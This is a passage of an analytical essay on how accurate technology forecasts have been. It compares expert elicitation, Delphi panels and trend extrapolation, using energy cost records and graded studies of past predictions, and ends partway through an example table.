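The *Delphi method*, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s and 1960s, replaces a meeting of experts with a series of questionnaires. The experts answer anonymously and give reasons. The organisers send everyone a summary, including the median answer, and invite them to revise. They repeat this until the answers stop changing or they reach a preset number of rounds. According to the National Academies survey, the design prevents one forceful person from dominating, but its emphasis on consensus may suppress useful dissent. Agreement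 in the last round is also weak evidence of accuracy, since people may move towards the median simply because it is the median.

Anonymity protects Delphi panellists from pressure to conform, but it also means that they don't risk their reputations by being wrong. Mass surveys are a cheap way to find out what a field believes, but they usually give respondents even less incentive to be accurate. Hundreds or thousands of people answer a questionnaire once, often quickly, and nobody will score an individual's answer about 2060. In a formal elicitation, an interviewer discourages careless answers by asking experts for their reasons, and test questions are used to score their accuracy.

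Forecasting tournaments reward accuracy most directly. The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran one from 2011 to 2015, in which teams gave probabilities for hundreds of mostly geopolitical events. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that most questions resolved between a month and a year later, and that the organisers used Brier scores. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) describes data from 2,365 forecasters who knew they would receive Brier scores and could see the top 20 on a leaderboard. This incentive is good but imperfect, because someone who cares only about reaching the top 20 may do better by giving extreme probabilities than honest ones.

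The bigger difficulty is that forecasters learn from seeing how questions resolve, and a question that resolves in 2050 gives them no feedback until then. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that tournaments are poorly suited to questions where feedback on accuracy is slow, and want to supplement accuracy scores with other measures of judgement.

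### What a median can and cannot fix

Suppose five experts forecast that a technology will cost $30, $40, $55, $70 and $90, and the actual cost is $50. The forecasts miss by $19 on average, but the median forecast of $55 misses by only $5, because some experts were too low and others too high.

Now suppose the cost turns out to be $20 because of a manufacturing method that none of the experts had heard of. The experts miss by $37 on average and their median misses by $35, so taking the median barely helped. When every forecast is on the same side of the outcome, the median's error is the middle expert's error. Asking another hundred people who hadn't heard of the method wouldn't help either.

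The same thing happens, less starkly, when experts share only part of their error. For a simple average of n forecasts, if each expert's error has variance σ² and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, then:

error variance of the average = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Adding experts shrinks the second term but not the first. If ρ is 0.5, four experts reduce the typical error by 21%, sixteen by 27%, and an unlimited number by 29%. Sixteen experts with independent errors would reduce it by 75%. Experts on a technology read the same papers and attend the same conferences, so some correlation is inevitable. Verdolini and colleagues cite research that found little gain after the first three or four experts, and advise looking for different kinds of people instead of more people.

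Some experts also miss by enormous factors. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that such misses are common enough in real expert data that averages of single-number forecasts may never converge, and adding experts can make them worse. Extreme answers affect a median much less than an average, because the median ignores how far away they are. Cooke, though, recommends combining the experts' probability distributions rather than using any combination of single numbers.

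Suppose one expert's 90% range is $10 to $20 and another's is $40 to $60. Averaging the endpoints gives $25 to $40, a range that both experts consider unlikely. Averaging the probabilities gives a range from a little above $10 to a little below $60, which preserves the disagreement. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) compared these approaches using 530 experts and 580 test questions. Combining the distributions and then taking the median did 46% better than combining the experts' medians. Also weighting the experts by past performance raised the improvement to 65%.

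### Ranges that are too narrow

Colson and Cooke calculate that a well-calibrated expert who gives ten 90% ranges would miss three or more by bad luck 7% of the time, and five or more only 0.2% of the time. They applied this sort of test to 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, in fields where the experts had real credentials. 87 experts scored above the usual 5% threshold and 233 below it. About a third had scores below 0.01%, which bad luck can't plausibly explain. The test also penalises medians that are consistently too high or too low, so overconfidence doesn't explain every failure. But according to the magazine Resources, some experts' 90% ranges have less than a 10% chance of containing the true value.

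The way a question is asked affects how overconfident the answers are. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) describes an experiment by Soll and Klayman in which people were more overconfident when they gave a single 80% range than when they gave its lower and upper bounds separately. Perhaps thinking about each bound brings different evidence to mind. Another procedure asks experts for a low value, a high value and a best guess, and then asks how confident they are in the range. In an experiment quoted in Overcoming Bias' *How To Survey Confidence*, 80% ranges from this procedure contained 68% of the true values, which the experimenters considered a substantial improvement on earlier studies.

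The best evidence on technology forecasts comes from *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts’ confidence*, by Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini. They pooled 16 elicitations in which 169 experts forecast the 2030 costs of nuclear power, solar power, biofuels, bioelectricity and carbon capture. For each forecast, they divided the width of the 80% range by the median. An expert whose 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles were $40, $60 and $90 would score 50/60, or 0.83.

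Experts who answered in person gave ranges 33% wider than those who answered online or by post, after the researchers adjusted for the technology, the expert's background and the assumed research budget. The extra width came from lower best-case costs, so the range in the example would go from $40–$90 to about $23–$90. Nemet and colleagues suggest that a good interviewer gets experts to consider more technological possibilities. They also acknowledge that experts who agree to a long interview may already be more open-minded, since interviews were not randomly assigned.

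Experts have often underestimated how far solar costs would fall, so the ranges probably most needed widening at the low end. But a wider range is not necessarily more accurate, and the 2030 costs are not yet known.

Technical experts may also give narrow ranges because they think mostly about the technology. In a pilot study, forecasters briefed on policy, economic and social factors that could affect a technology's future gave wider ranges than those who received no help. The researchers propose going back and forth between technical experts and people who understand policy and how technologies spread. As with the interviews, the wider ranges are a good sign only if people were too certain before.

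### Anchoring and straight-line thinking

*Anchoring* means relying too heavily on the first number that comes to mind, which in technology forecasting is often today's value. If a technology costs $100 today and an expert's reasoning implies a future cost of $40, an anchored expert might say $70. When costs are falling, anchored experts therefore underestimate progress. In the extreme case, their forecast is the same as the no-change forecast.

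It is hard to show that anchoring caused a particular error, because an expert may have good reasons to expect little change. In the elicitations that Verdolini and colleagues reviewed, solar experts mostly expected costs to fall at about their long-run historical rate. Most of these studies took place before prices began to fall much faster in 2010. Verdolini and colleagues were unsure whether the experts had missed a lasting change or had correctly ignored a temporary one. Module prices fell by roughly 20% a year between early 2016 and 2025, so a lasting change now looks more likely. But these experts seem to have relied more on the old rate of decline than on the current price, and a trend forecast would have been wrong in the same way.

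People also tend to forecast exponential growth as if it were linear. Suppose the computing power that a dollar buys has doubled from 100 units to 200 in two years. Someone who expects another 100 units every two years will forecast 700 units ten years from now. If the doubling continues, the figure will be 6,400. Psychologists have found errors of this kind in laboratory experiments since the 1970s.

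When costs are falling, however, the same mistake of assuming straight-line change leads to overestimating progress. If a price falls from $100 to $90 in a year, a straight line reaches zero nine years later, while a steady 10% annual decline reaches about $35. So straight-line thinking about prices can't explain why experts expected solar panels to stay more expensive than they did. It more plausibly explains forecasts that underestimate rising quantities, such as computing power.

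### Who answers, and what the question asks

The people who know most about a technology often work on it, and may like it more than others do. *Past speculations of the future* cites an analysis of German and Austrian Delphi studies from the 1990s in which respondents who rated their own knowledge highest tended to be more optimistic than those who rated theirs slightly lower. Armstrong and Brodie (1999), in *Forecasting for Marketing*, conclude that great expertise helps people assess the current situation but matters surprisingly little for forecasting change. If they are right, adding some well-informed outsiders to a panel should not make its forecasts much less accurate.

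Experts' professional background and nationality also affect their forecasts, but not in a consistent direction. Nemet and colleagues found that academics gave ranges about 12% wider than industry experts did. Academics' best-case costs were lower than industry's for nuclear power and carbon capture but higher for biofuels. European experts' ranges were 12% narrower than Americans', mostly because of biofuels. In *The future(s) of unpaid work*, a Delphi study of how far machines could take over housework, male experts were notably optimistic in the UK and pessimistic in Japan. The sample was too small to generalise to all AI experts, but recruiting from only one of these groups would have produced a quite different forecast.

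Wording can shift answers as well, as it does in surveys of AI researchers. Asking for percentiles tends to produce ranges that are too narrow. Asking for the probability of reaching a stated cost avoids some of this, but experts can anchor on the stated cost. Studies can also use the same label for different things. Several energy studies asked for costs under a "high" public research budget. For solar power, this meant about $4.1 billion a year in the Harvard study and $342 million in a study by the Fondazione Eni Enrico Mattei, an Italian research institute. If the two panels gave different costs under "high" funding, the difference might reflect the budgets rather than disagreement about solar power.

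## Energy costs: the two methods tested on the same technologies

Energy offers some of the fairest tests of the two methods because it has long cost records and many old expert forecasts that researchers can now check. The most direct test is the 2021 study by Meng, Way, Verdolini and Anadon, *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. Verdolini and Anadon had spent years studying expert elicitation, and Way works on forecasting costs from past trends.

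### Six technologies in 2019

The team collected 25 sets of expert forecasts from 2007 to 2016 and 25 sets of observed data on costs and deployment. These covered 32 technologies, but only six had both expert forecasts and observed costs for 2019. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists these as nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two types of electrolyser (the equipment that splits water to make hydrogen).

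The researchers used four statistical methods to forecast each technology's 2019 cost from various past years. Some methods tied cost to cumulative installed capacity, as in Wright's law, and the others tied it to time, as in Moore's law. Each method produced a median and a 90% range, which the researchers compared with the experts' forecasts and the actual cost.

CMCC reports that the statistical methods' 90% ranges were much more likely than the experts' to contain the 2019 cost, and that their medians were closer to it for five of the six technologies. Some of the experts' ranges contained the outcome, and some statistical methods did better than others. Both approaches' medians were too high for five of the six technologies, so both generally underestimated how far costs would fall.

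The models' ranges may have contained more of the actual costs partly because they were wider. In the team's 2030 cost forecasts for ten technologies, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. If this was also true of the 2019 forecasts, the models' ranges would have contained more outcomes even if the two methods' medians had been equally accurate. That would still count in the models' favour, but width can't explain why their medians were closer to the actual costs.

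Six technologies is a very small sample. If both methods were equally likely to be closer on each technology, the models would still be closer on at least five of the six about 11% of the time. This calculation also treats the technologies as independent, but two are kinds of wind power and two are kinds of electrolyser. The researchers warn against concluding that models do better in most cases, because they compared few technologies and none of the forecasts extended more than ten years ahead.

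The researchers think both methods underestimated progress because climate policies and social and market forces changed the whole energy sector. The five medians that were too high may therefore mostly reflect how unusually good the 2010s were for clean energy.

Hindsight may also have helped the models. The experts made their forecasts between 2007 and 2016, whereas the researchers chose the statistical methods afterwards. This probably didn't matter much, because Wright's law and Moore's law are both decades older than the forecasts.

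The 2030 forecasts will provide another test, because the models' cost forecasts were lower than the experts' for the more modular technologies and higher for the less modular ones. Solar panels are highly modular, since factories make millions of small, nearly identical units, while a nuclear power station is a large construction project. If the models' forecasts are right again, experts will have expected too little progress from factory products and too much from construction projects.

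### Wind experts, five years later

Wind power gives a closer view of how experts go wrong, because researchers put similar questions to two panels five years apart. *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (Wiser, Jenni and colleagues, 2016) reports the first survey, of 163 experts in 2015. They forecast the levelised cost of wind power, the average cost of a unit of electricity over a project's life, including construction, maintenance and finance. Each expert gave median, high and low forecasts. The low forecast was meant to be one that the actual cost had only a 10% chance of falling below.

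Between 2014 and 2019, the cost of onshore wind fell by 28% to 36% (roughly 6% to 9% a year), depending on the data source. The cost of offshore wind fell by 28% to 49%. Both fell much further than the typical expert had expected, even in the low-cost case. According to Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021), virtually all forecasts from around 2015 were wrong, not just these experts'.

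For onshore wind, extending the long-run cost trend would have produced a forecast about as wrong as the median expert's. Over the long run, costs had fallen by 10% to 20% with each doubling of capacity, and the experts' median forecasts were consistent with that rate. From 2014 to 2019, however, costs fell by 35% to 46% per doubling.

The experts forecast offshore wind costs better than a simple trend would have. Some studies found that costs rose between 2000 and 2014, so extrapolating that trend would probably have predicted further increases. The experts correctly expected costs to fall, but greatly underestimated how fast. Expert judgement should have an advantage in cases like this, where people in the industry could see changes coming that were not yet in the cost data.

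The experts were right that larger turbines would reduce costs, but they underestimated how quickly turbines would grow. They considered size the most important factor, because fewer large turbines are needed for the same output. In 2015, they expected the typical European offshore turbine to grow from 3.4 megawatts in 2014 to 11 megawatts in 2030. It had already reached 7 megawatts by 2019, so nearly half of the expected growth had happened in less than a third of the time. Onshore turbines in Europe and North America were similarly ahead of the experts' forecasts.

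Berkeley Lab suggests several other reasons for the error, though it acknowledges they are speculative. Governments increasingly held auctions in which developers had to compete on price, and the offshore industry became better at producing foundations and other parts. Interest rates and material prices were also low. Experts in the survey had been told to ignore changes in these two, so it would be unfair to blame them for that part of the error. But adjusting for both removes only a small part of the error, perhaps 5% of the cost of onshore wind.

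The more accurate experts tended to give lower forecasts and to leave a larger gap between their median and low-cost estimates. For offshore wind, a small group the researchers had chosen in advance as leading experts was also more accurate than the rest. Whether someone worked for a manufacturer, a developer or a university made no detectable difference. These comparisons cover only five years, and people who gave low forecasts would have looked accurate in any period when costs fell quickly.

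In 2020, the researchers surveyed 140 experts, who expected wind power in 2050 to cost about half of what the first panel had predicted. But almost all of that revision came from the lower starting cost. The second panel expected costs to fall by 37% to 49% between 2019 and 2050, roughly the same percentage decline that the first panel had expected from a much higher starting cost. For onshore wind, the new forecasts implied that costs would fall by about 13% per doubling, well within the old long-run range.

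So the second panel updated the level of costs but not their rate of decline. A random walk with drift works similarly, since it starts from the latest cost and applies an average rate from a long history. This approach is sensible if the fast progress of 2014–2019 was temporary, but if it was lasting, the second panel has probably repeated the first one's mistake.

The second survey removed one possible source of anchoring. The first had given respondents a figure for the cost in 2014, which they could change or leave alone, while the second asked them to supply their own starting cost. The expected percentage decline hardly changed, so the figure provided in the first survey was probably not the main cause of the error.

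### Solar power and the models behind climate policy

Many of the best-known energy forecasts come from *energy-economy models* rather than plain extrapolation or elicitation. These models calculate how a country or the world could meet its energy needs and climate targets at the lowest cost. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, draws on the results. The modelling teams usually call these results projections, because they describe what would happen under certain assumptions, but readers often need a forecast and use them as one.

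*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) compared such projections with what happened to solar power. Nine modelling teams had produced 2,905 projections of how quickly the investment cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and every projection was below 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year.

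These rates look closer together than they are, because the differences compound over ten years:

| | Annual fall | Cost in 2020, as a share of 2010 | Forecast divided by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average model projection | 2.6% | 77% | 3.9 |
| Upper limit of the projections | 6% | 54% | 2.7 |
| Long-run trend | 10% | 35% | 1.8 |
| Outcome | 15% | 20% | 1.0 |

The third row is an illustration, not a published forecast. It applies the approximate long-run rate at which solar costs had fallen. It would have been wrong by a factor of nearly two, but much closer than any of the 2,905 projections.

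Many of these models include Wright's law, but the limits that modellers place on it cause problems. In a model that minimises the cost of the energy system, building a lot of solar power makes it cheap, and the model may then project a switch to solar faster than anyone could build the panels. Modellers prevent this by capping the speed of construction or by setting a *floor cost*, a level below which the cost can never fall. Way and colleagues found that actual solar costs had repeatedly fallen below these floors. Both kinds of limit push the projections towards slower growth and higher costs.

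A floor can be reasonable. Baumgärtner and Farmer's floor for wind power comes from measured data, and new data could prove it wrong. Way and colleagues object to floors that modellers assume, and say they know of no empirical evidence for them.

The energy-economy models also underestimated how much solar power people would install. Under Wright's law, costs fall more slowly when less is installed, so some of the error in the cost projections may have come from underestimating deployment. Way and colleagues' hindcasts avoid this problem by using actual deployment figures, which forecasters at the time would not have had.

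Those hindcasts covered solar power, wind power, batteries and PEM electrolysers, one of the two electrolyser types in the 2019 comparison. Most later costs for solar, wind and batteries were within the forecasts' 95% ranges. The electrolyser forecasts were less accurate because the cost record was short and erratic, but their ranges were wide enough to allow for this.

Besides the hindcasts, there is at least one real forecast. Way and colleagues cite a forecast of 2020 solar costs, published in 2010, that used a simple version of Wright's law. It was far more accurate than any projection from the energy-economy models or the International Energy Agency at the time. Hindsight could not have helped this forecast, though a single success may be luck.

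Way and colleagues say that the same models and the International Energy Agency make better projections for fossil fuels, whose prices have no long-run trend. Their record on solar power therefore shows how well they forecast a technology that is improving quickly, but it is a poor guide to their forecasts of coal prices.

### Batteries and the newest comparisons

More recently, forecasts for batteries had a similar result. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025) discusses a database of 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks. Together, the forecasts implied a battery pack price of around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Pack prices reached that level in 2024.

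The same paper recommends learning curves instead. It finds that battery prices have fallen by 28% with each doubling of cumulative production, and that this curve explains 99% of the variation in past prices. But this close fit doesn't test forecasting, because the curve was fitted to known prices while the experts had to predict prices they had not seen. A fair comparison would need a hindcast from the date of each expert forecast. The 1,100 forecasts also come from many publications rather than one structured elicitation.

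The curve's forecast for 2050 is $27 per kilowatt-hour. If the price falls 28% with each doubling, it would drop from $100 to $27 in four doublings. Battery production has been growing by 60% a year, and at that rate four doublings would take about six years. Continued 60% growth until 2050 would produce nearly 18 doublings and a price of about 30 cents. The $27 forecast therefore implies that production growth slows sharply, and the date of that slowdown affects the forecast price far more than small errors in the 28% do.

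Forecasters seem not to have fully corrected the old bias. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025), a collection of cost data for people who build energy models, notes that many projections are still too pessimistic about solar power and batteries.

The forecast for electrolysers depends on assumptions about how learning spreads between types and regions, and *The structure of technological learning* concludes that no single assumption is right for every purpose. This makes the electrolyser results in the 2019 comparison harder to generalise, because a different but equally reasonable model might have been more or less accurate.

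### Nuclear power and offshore wind

Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries all became much cheaper, so testing the two methods on them doesn't reveal how the methods perform when costs stay the same or rise. Way and colleagues think costs have stayed roughly constant for the vast majority of technologies. Carbon capture has been in commercial use for about 50 years, mainly to help extract oil, and has not become cheaper, so the no-change forecast would have been hard to beat.

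Gambhir, Green and colleagues (2021), in *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?*, compared the construction cost of nuclear power since 2012 with three kinds of forecast: one from a learning curve, one from an elicitation of US experts, and one from a UK engineering assessment, in which analysts divide a power station into components and estimate the future cost of each. Costs rose faster than in any of the three forecasts.

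The learning curve's failure is the most surprising, because its range apparently allowed for rising costs. The range drew partly on a study of France's nuclear programme, where costs had risen as the country built more reactors. Gambhir and colleagues attribute the increase to the overruns typical of very large projects, the lack of a standard design, and reactors that became larger and more complex. They also cite research suggesting that a shrinking industry loses the skills it needs to build cheaply.

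Nuclear power is the clearest evidence that experts do not always underestimate progress. The US nuclear cost forecasts that Farmer and Lafond cite were far too low, whereas experts' cost forecasts for solar and wind power were too high. This may be because experts tend to expect moderate improvement in whatever they study, which is too little for solar panels and too much for reactors. Nuclear experts may also have had more reason to defend their industry. Lowering every expert cost forecast to correct for excessive caution would have made the nuclear forecasts worse.

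Gambhir and colleagues ran the same comparison for offshore wind, starting from 2014, and found the opposite error. Costs fell faster than the learning curve, the experts or the engineering assessment had predicted. The researchers think the forecasters overlooked how several kinds of support would work together. In the UK, for example, the government guaranteed prices to developers and set out to build a supply chain and reduce the risks for investors. Manufacturers also learned from each generation of larger turbines.

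These comparisons are rougher than the one for 2019. They put estimates for the UK, the United States and the whole world on the same chart, and use one set of global figures for the actual costs. The forecasts used different assumptions and were not all for the same thing. But the errors were large and in the same direction for all three methods, so differences in coverage probably don't fully explain them.

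The offshore forecast also depended heavily on the choice of data. The learning rates in the comparison came from only two studies, with data from 1985 to 2001, and implied that costs would fall by 5% to 19% per doubling. Extrapolating the cost increases reported for 2000 to 2014 would instead have produced a forecast of rising costs. Both extrapolations would have been wrong, but the first would have correctly predicted that costs would fall.

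This is a problem for Way and colleagues' approach, which uses different methods for technologies that are improving and those that are not. They argue that rates of improvement are remarkably consistent, so a technology's past should show which group it belongs in. That works for solar power, which has been getting cheaper since the 1950s. But the approach might well have misclassified offshore wind in 2014, just before its costs began to fall quickly.

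Gambhir and colleagues propose looking beyond past costs to the conditions that help a technology improve, such as growing markets, public acceptance and links between researchers and manufacturers. These conditions fit what happened to both offshore wind and nuclear power. But the researchers acknowledge that such conditions are easy to find after a technology has succeeded, and they have not shown that anyone could have used them to forecast better. To test the idea, analysts would have to rate a range of technologies on these conditions before their costs changed.

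The size of each unit is easier to measure in advance. Gambhir and colleagues cite research finding that technologies made in smaller units tend to have higher learning rates. That fits solar panels and nuclear reactors well, but it fits offshore wind less well because its costs fell fastest while the turbines were getting bigger.

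## Graded predictions about other technologies

The energy studies tested both methods on the same few technologies. Most of the evidence outside energy is cruder. Researchers collect old predictions, such as a claim that a certain machine would exist by 2000, and mark each right or wrong. These collections cover far more technologies than the energy studies, but they rarely include predictions made by different methods on the same question, and the scores depend heavily on what the graders counted as right.

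### Success rates by method

The US Department of Defense commissioned two of these studies to get a baseline for judging new forecasting methods. A team at the Tauri Group, a consultancy, took forecasts from published documents and looked up whether and when each event had happened. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. For example, a prediction made in 1990 for 2000 would succeed if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

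The first study, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), checked about 310 forecasts and recorded nine attributes of each. It found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did, even though the 30% rule gives longer forecasts a wider margin.

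Asking experts produced the most forecasts of events that eventually happened, whether or not they happened on time. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best for predicting whether something will happen, while quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

Carie Mullins, a member of the team, led a larger follow-up for the department in 2012. According to New Space Economy, a space industry website, the researchers extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and managed to check 1,055 of them. Forecasts based on numerical trends again did best.

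A third study, for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, covered only forecasts at least ten years ahead. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, drew on 16 documents from the 1960s to 2000, which made predictions about population, the economy and natural resources as well as technology. Researchers looked up the outcomes, usually in at least two sources, and a senior analyst checked their work. They settled 435 forecasts and left 12 extreme misses out of the statistical analysis. These are the results for the five methods with more than ten forecasts each:

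| Method | Forecasts | Happened near the predicted date | Happened at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 78 | 49% | 67% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 36 | 42% | 69% |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 59% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 128 | 31% | 50% |
| Expert sourcing | 58 | 17% | 33% |

Quantitative trends did significantly better than scenarios and experts. Their lead over models and qualitative trends could easily be chance.

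Two of the earlier findings did not hold up. Experts had the lowest share of predicted events that happened, so in this sample they were worst at predicting whether an event would happen as well as when. Fye and colleagues reported the number of such events rather than the share, and the number also depends on how many forecasts each method contributed. Accuracy also did not fall with longer time horizons. Success rates were 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 37% for longer forecasts.

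### A hundred predictions for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, of the Hudson Institute think tank, published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight people with scientific backgrounds in industry and universities rate each prediction on a five-point scale, from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (one that made them wonder what the forecasters were thinking). A prediction counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

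About 45% of the predictions passed. The futurist Andy Hines wondered why the score was so low and later graded the same list alone. Using a strict standard, Hines found that 49% had clearly happened and another 25% were close.

About 80% of the predictions about computers and communication were right, but fewer than about half were right in every other field. The best-rated predictions included the pervasive use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

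Albright thinks the computing predictions did well because the underlying technologies were already on sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost in 1967. Cheaper components also let more people experiment and contribute, which helped to keep the trends going. If this is right, a long-running trend can help even forecasters who never fit a curve to it. Kahn and Wiener were using judgement, and they could not have inferred from a falling cost per calculation alone that businesses would fill their offices with computers. But Albright offered the explanation after seeing the scores, and other differences between computing and fields such as medicine might also explain them.

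Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better than 45%. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind the list, which is ambiguous. Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the 2018 study for Open Philanthropy, inferred what they probably meant from their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations (*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, 2016). They would bet on these at even money, "give or take a factor of five", which means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. They must therefore have considered the 100 "very likely" innovations more than 83% likely, so they were hugely overconfident.

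It is harder to say whether 45% is a bad score, because nobody in 1967 asked other experts about the same 100 innovations for comparison. Muehlhauser notes that many of the predictions were radical and specific, and getting nearly half of those right could be more impressive than getting 90% of a cautious list right.

### How the marking rule changes the score

The highest scores come from military technology. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of which was a thriller. Both researchers held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory. Ten senior Army scientists independently scored the predictions in the fields they knew, on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). When the scientists disagreed, the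 researchers chose the prevailing view instead of averaging the scores, and gave extra consideration to those who knew the field best.

The average score was 0.76. Predictions about information technology, such as sensors, electronic warfare and command systems, averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. This resembles Albright's result, though Kott and Perconti say the reasons are far from obvious.

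The researchers also reported that, by more generous standards, 81% of the predictions were at least half right and 89% pointed to a field where research had advanced and was still active. The 89% is a weak measure of accuracy because a prediction can meet that standard without coming true. The researchers also decided themselves which predictions met it, instead of leaving that to the panel.

Kott and Perconti observe that 0.76 is far higher than the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for long-range forecasts. Much of the gap probably comes from how the predictions were graded. In the Army study, a prediction counted as entirely true if anyone in any technologically developed country had tested a complete system, put it on sale or used it experimentally at any time up to 2020. The Tauri Group's rule, by contrast, also penalised events that came too early.

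One prediction in Mullins's collection shows how much this matters. In 1964, experts forecast that soldiers would carry a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984. Mullins's team matched the weapon to the bazooka, which dates from 1942, and marked the forecast as a failure that missed by 42 years, whereas the Army rule would have given it a score of 1.

Graders can also disagree about the same list of predictions. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis claimed that 86% of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions had been right. Dan Luu, who has graded the predictions of well-known futurists, checked the list Diamandis cited and put the figure at 7%. Because careful readers can differ this much, a success rate from a single grader is weak evidence about a forecaster and even weaker evidence about a forecasting method.

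### Vague wording, missing probabilities and no baseline

Muehlhauser had hoped to learn from these studies how far ahead a grantmaker could usefully forecast, but in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) he concludes that it is difficult to learn much of value from them, including the one he had commissioned.

Many old predictions are too vague to grade. In 1964, experts predicted that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet could make this true in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. The experts also predicted that "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases would be available in 2000. Vaccines against particular diseases were already common in 1964, so they presumably meant something more, but it isn't clear what.

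Mullins interpreted vague terms with a fixed dictionary. "Several" meant four to ten, "significant" meant more than 15%, and "soon" meant within five years. This makes the grading consistent, but the forecasters had not agreed to these definitions. A forecaster who predicted a "significant" rise would be marked wrong if the rise was 12%.

The dictionary also turned degrees of confidence into yes-or-no predictions. It treated "likely" and "probably" as "will happen" and excluded predictions that something "may" happen. Kott and Perconti similarly removed caveats, so "possible if research succeeds" became "will be available". Without probabilities, no one can calculate a Brier score or tell whether a forecaster was overconfident.

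A baseline would show how hard the questions were. Some forecasting tournaments have a simple one. If the question is whether a country's borders will expand, shrink or stay the same, a random guess is right a third of the time. One of the studies that Kott and Perconti review allows a similar comparison. In 1981, forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirteen of the predictions were right. Someone tossing a coin would get at least that many right only about 5% of the time, although a well-informed person might have found some of the outcomes obvious.

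A random guess is much harder to define for a dated prediction. Mullins assumed that an event was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years and that the guesser chose a forecast length at random, from one to 36 years. That gives a 21% chance of success. Muehlhauser finds this model unconvincing. One good reason to agree is that the model treats every event as happening within the 59 years, whereas 187 of the 423 forecasts in the analysis were of things that had not happened.

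The 21% is also an average over forecasts of very different lengths. The margin widens with the forecast's length, so under the same model a random guess has a 12% chance of success at ten years and a 32% chance at 30. Mullins's success rate of about a third at every horizon would therefore be well above chance at ten years and close to chance at 30.

The results also do not support Mullins's conclusion that every method beats a random guess. Experts succeeded 17% of the time, below the 21% for random guessing. Given the statistical test, this shortfall could be due to chance, but that is not evidence that the experts did better than guessing.

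### Did forecasters expect too much or too little?

Expert forecasts of solar and wind costs were mostly too pessimistic about progress. Fye and colleagues and Mullins both found no such bias, reporting that the forecasts they studied were as likely to be too early as too late. But a timing error can be calculated only if the predicted event has happened, so Mullins's calculation leaves out the 187 forecasts of events that had not happened, many of which were too optimistic.

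Of the 58 expert forecasts, 39 had not come true at all. The other 19 came true about six years earlier than predicted, on average. Those 19 alone would look like strong evidence that experts underestimate progress, which is misleading because these experts were too cautious about some inventions and far too hopeful about others.

Lists of predictions also leave out the inventions that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti consider this perhaps the most serious limitation of their study, since failing to foresee a new weapon is as serious a mistake as predicting one that never arrives. A forecaster who predicts ten inventions, eight of which appear, scores 80% even after missing fifty others. These studies therefore can't show whether forecasters underestimated progress overall. Cost records are better for that, because the cost of solar power in 2020 can be measured whether or not anyone predicted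 it.

### Does knowing the field help?

If these collections favour trends over experts, it may be because expertise adds little. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions from that period with what followed. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject was unrelated to it. Predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

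Luu came to nearly the opposite view. The well-known futurists did badly, often because they applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew little about. The people with better records had deep knowledge of what they were forecasting. But Luu chose those people from memory after every futurist on the original list had done poorly, and people tend to remember forecasters who turned out to be right.

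Kurzweil relied on trends, but Luu's main complaint is that he did not follow the data, so his 7% score is weak evidence against extrapolation. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. According to Luu, the actual rate was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Extending the US rate by a fixed rule would have predicted a gain of about two years over the decade. Kurzweil rounded the rate up and assumed that it would accelerate, which is a judgement about a trend rather than trend extrapolation in the sense used here.

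### When one method gets the easier questions

Comparing success rates can give the wrong answer about which method is better, even when the forecasts are precisely worded and marked without error. Suppose 100 trend forecasts and 100 expert forecasts include easy questions about things that change slowly, such as a city's population, and hard questions about when someone will invent something new.

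| | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | All questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
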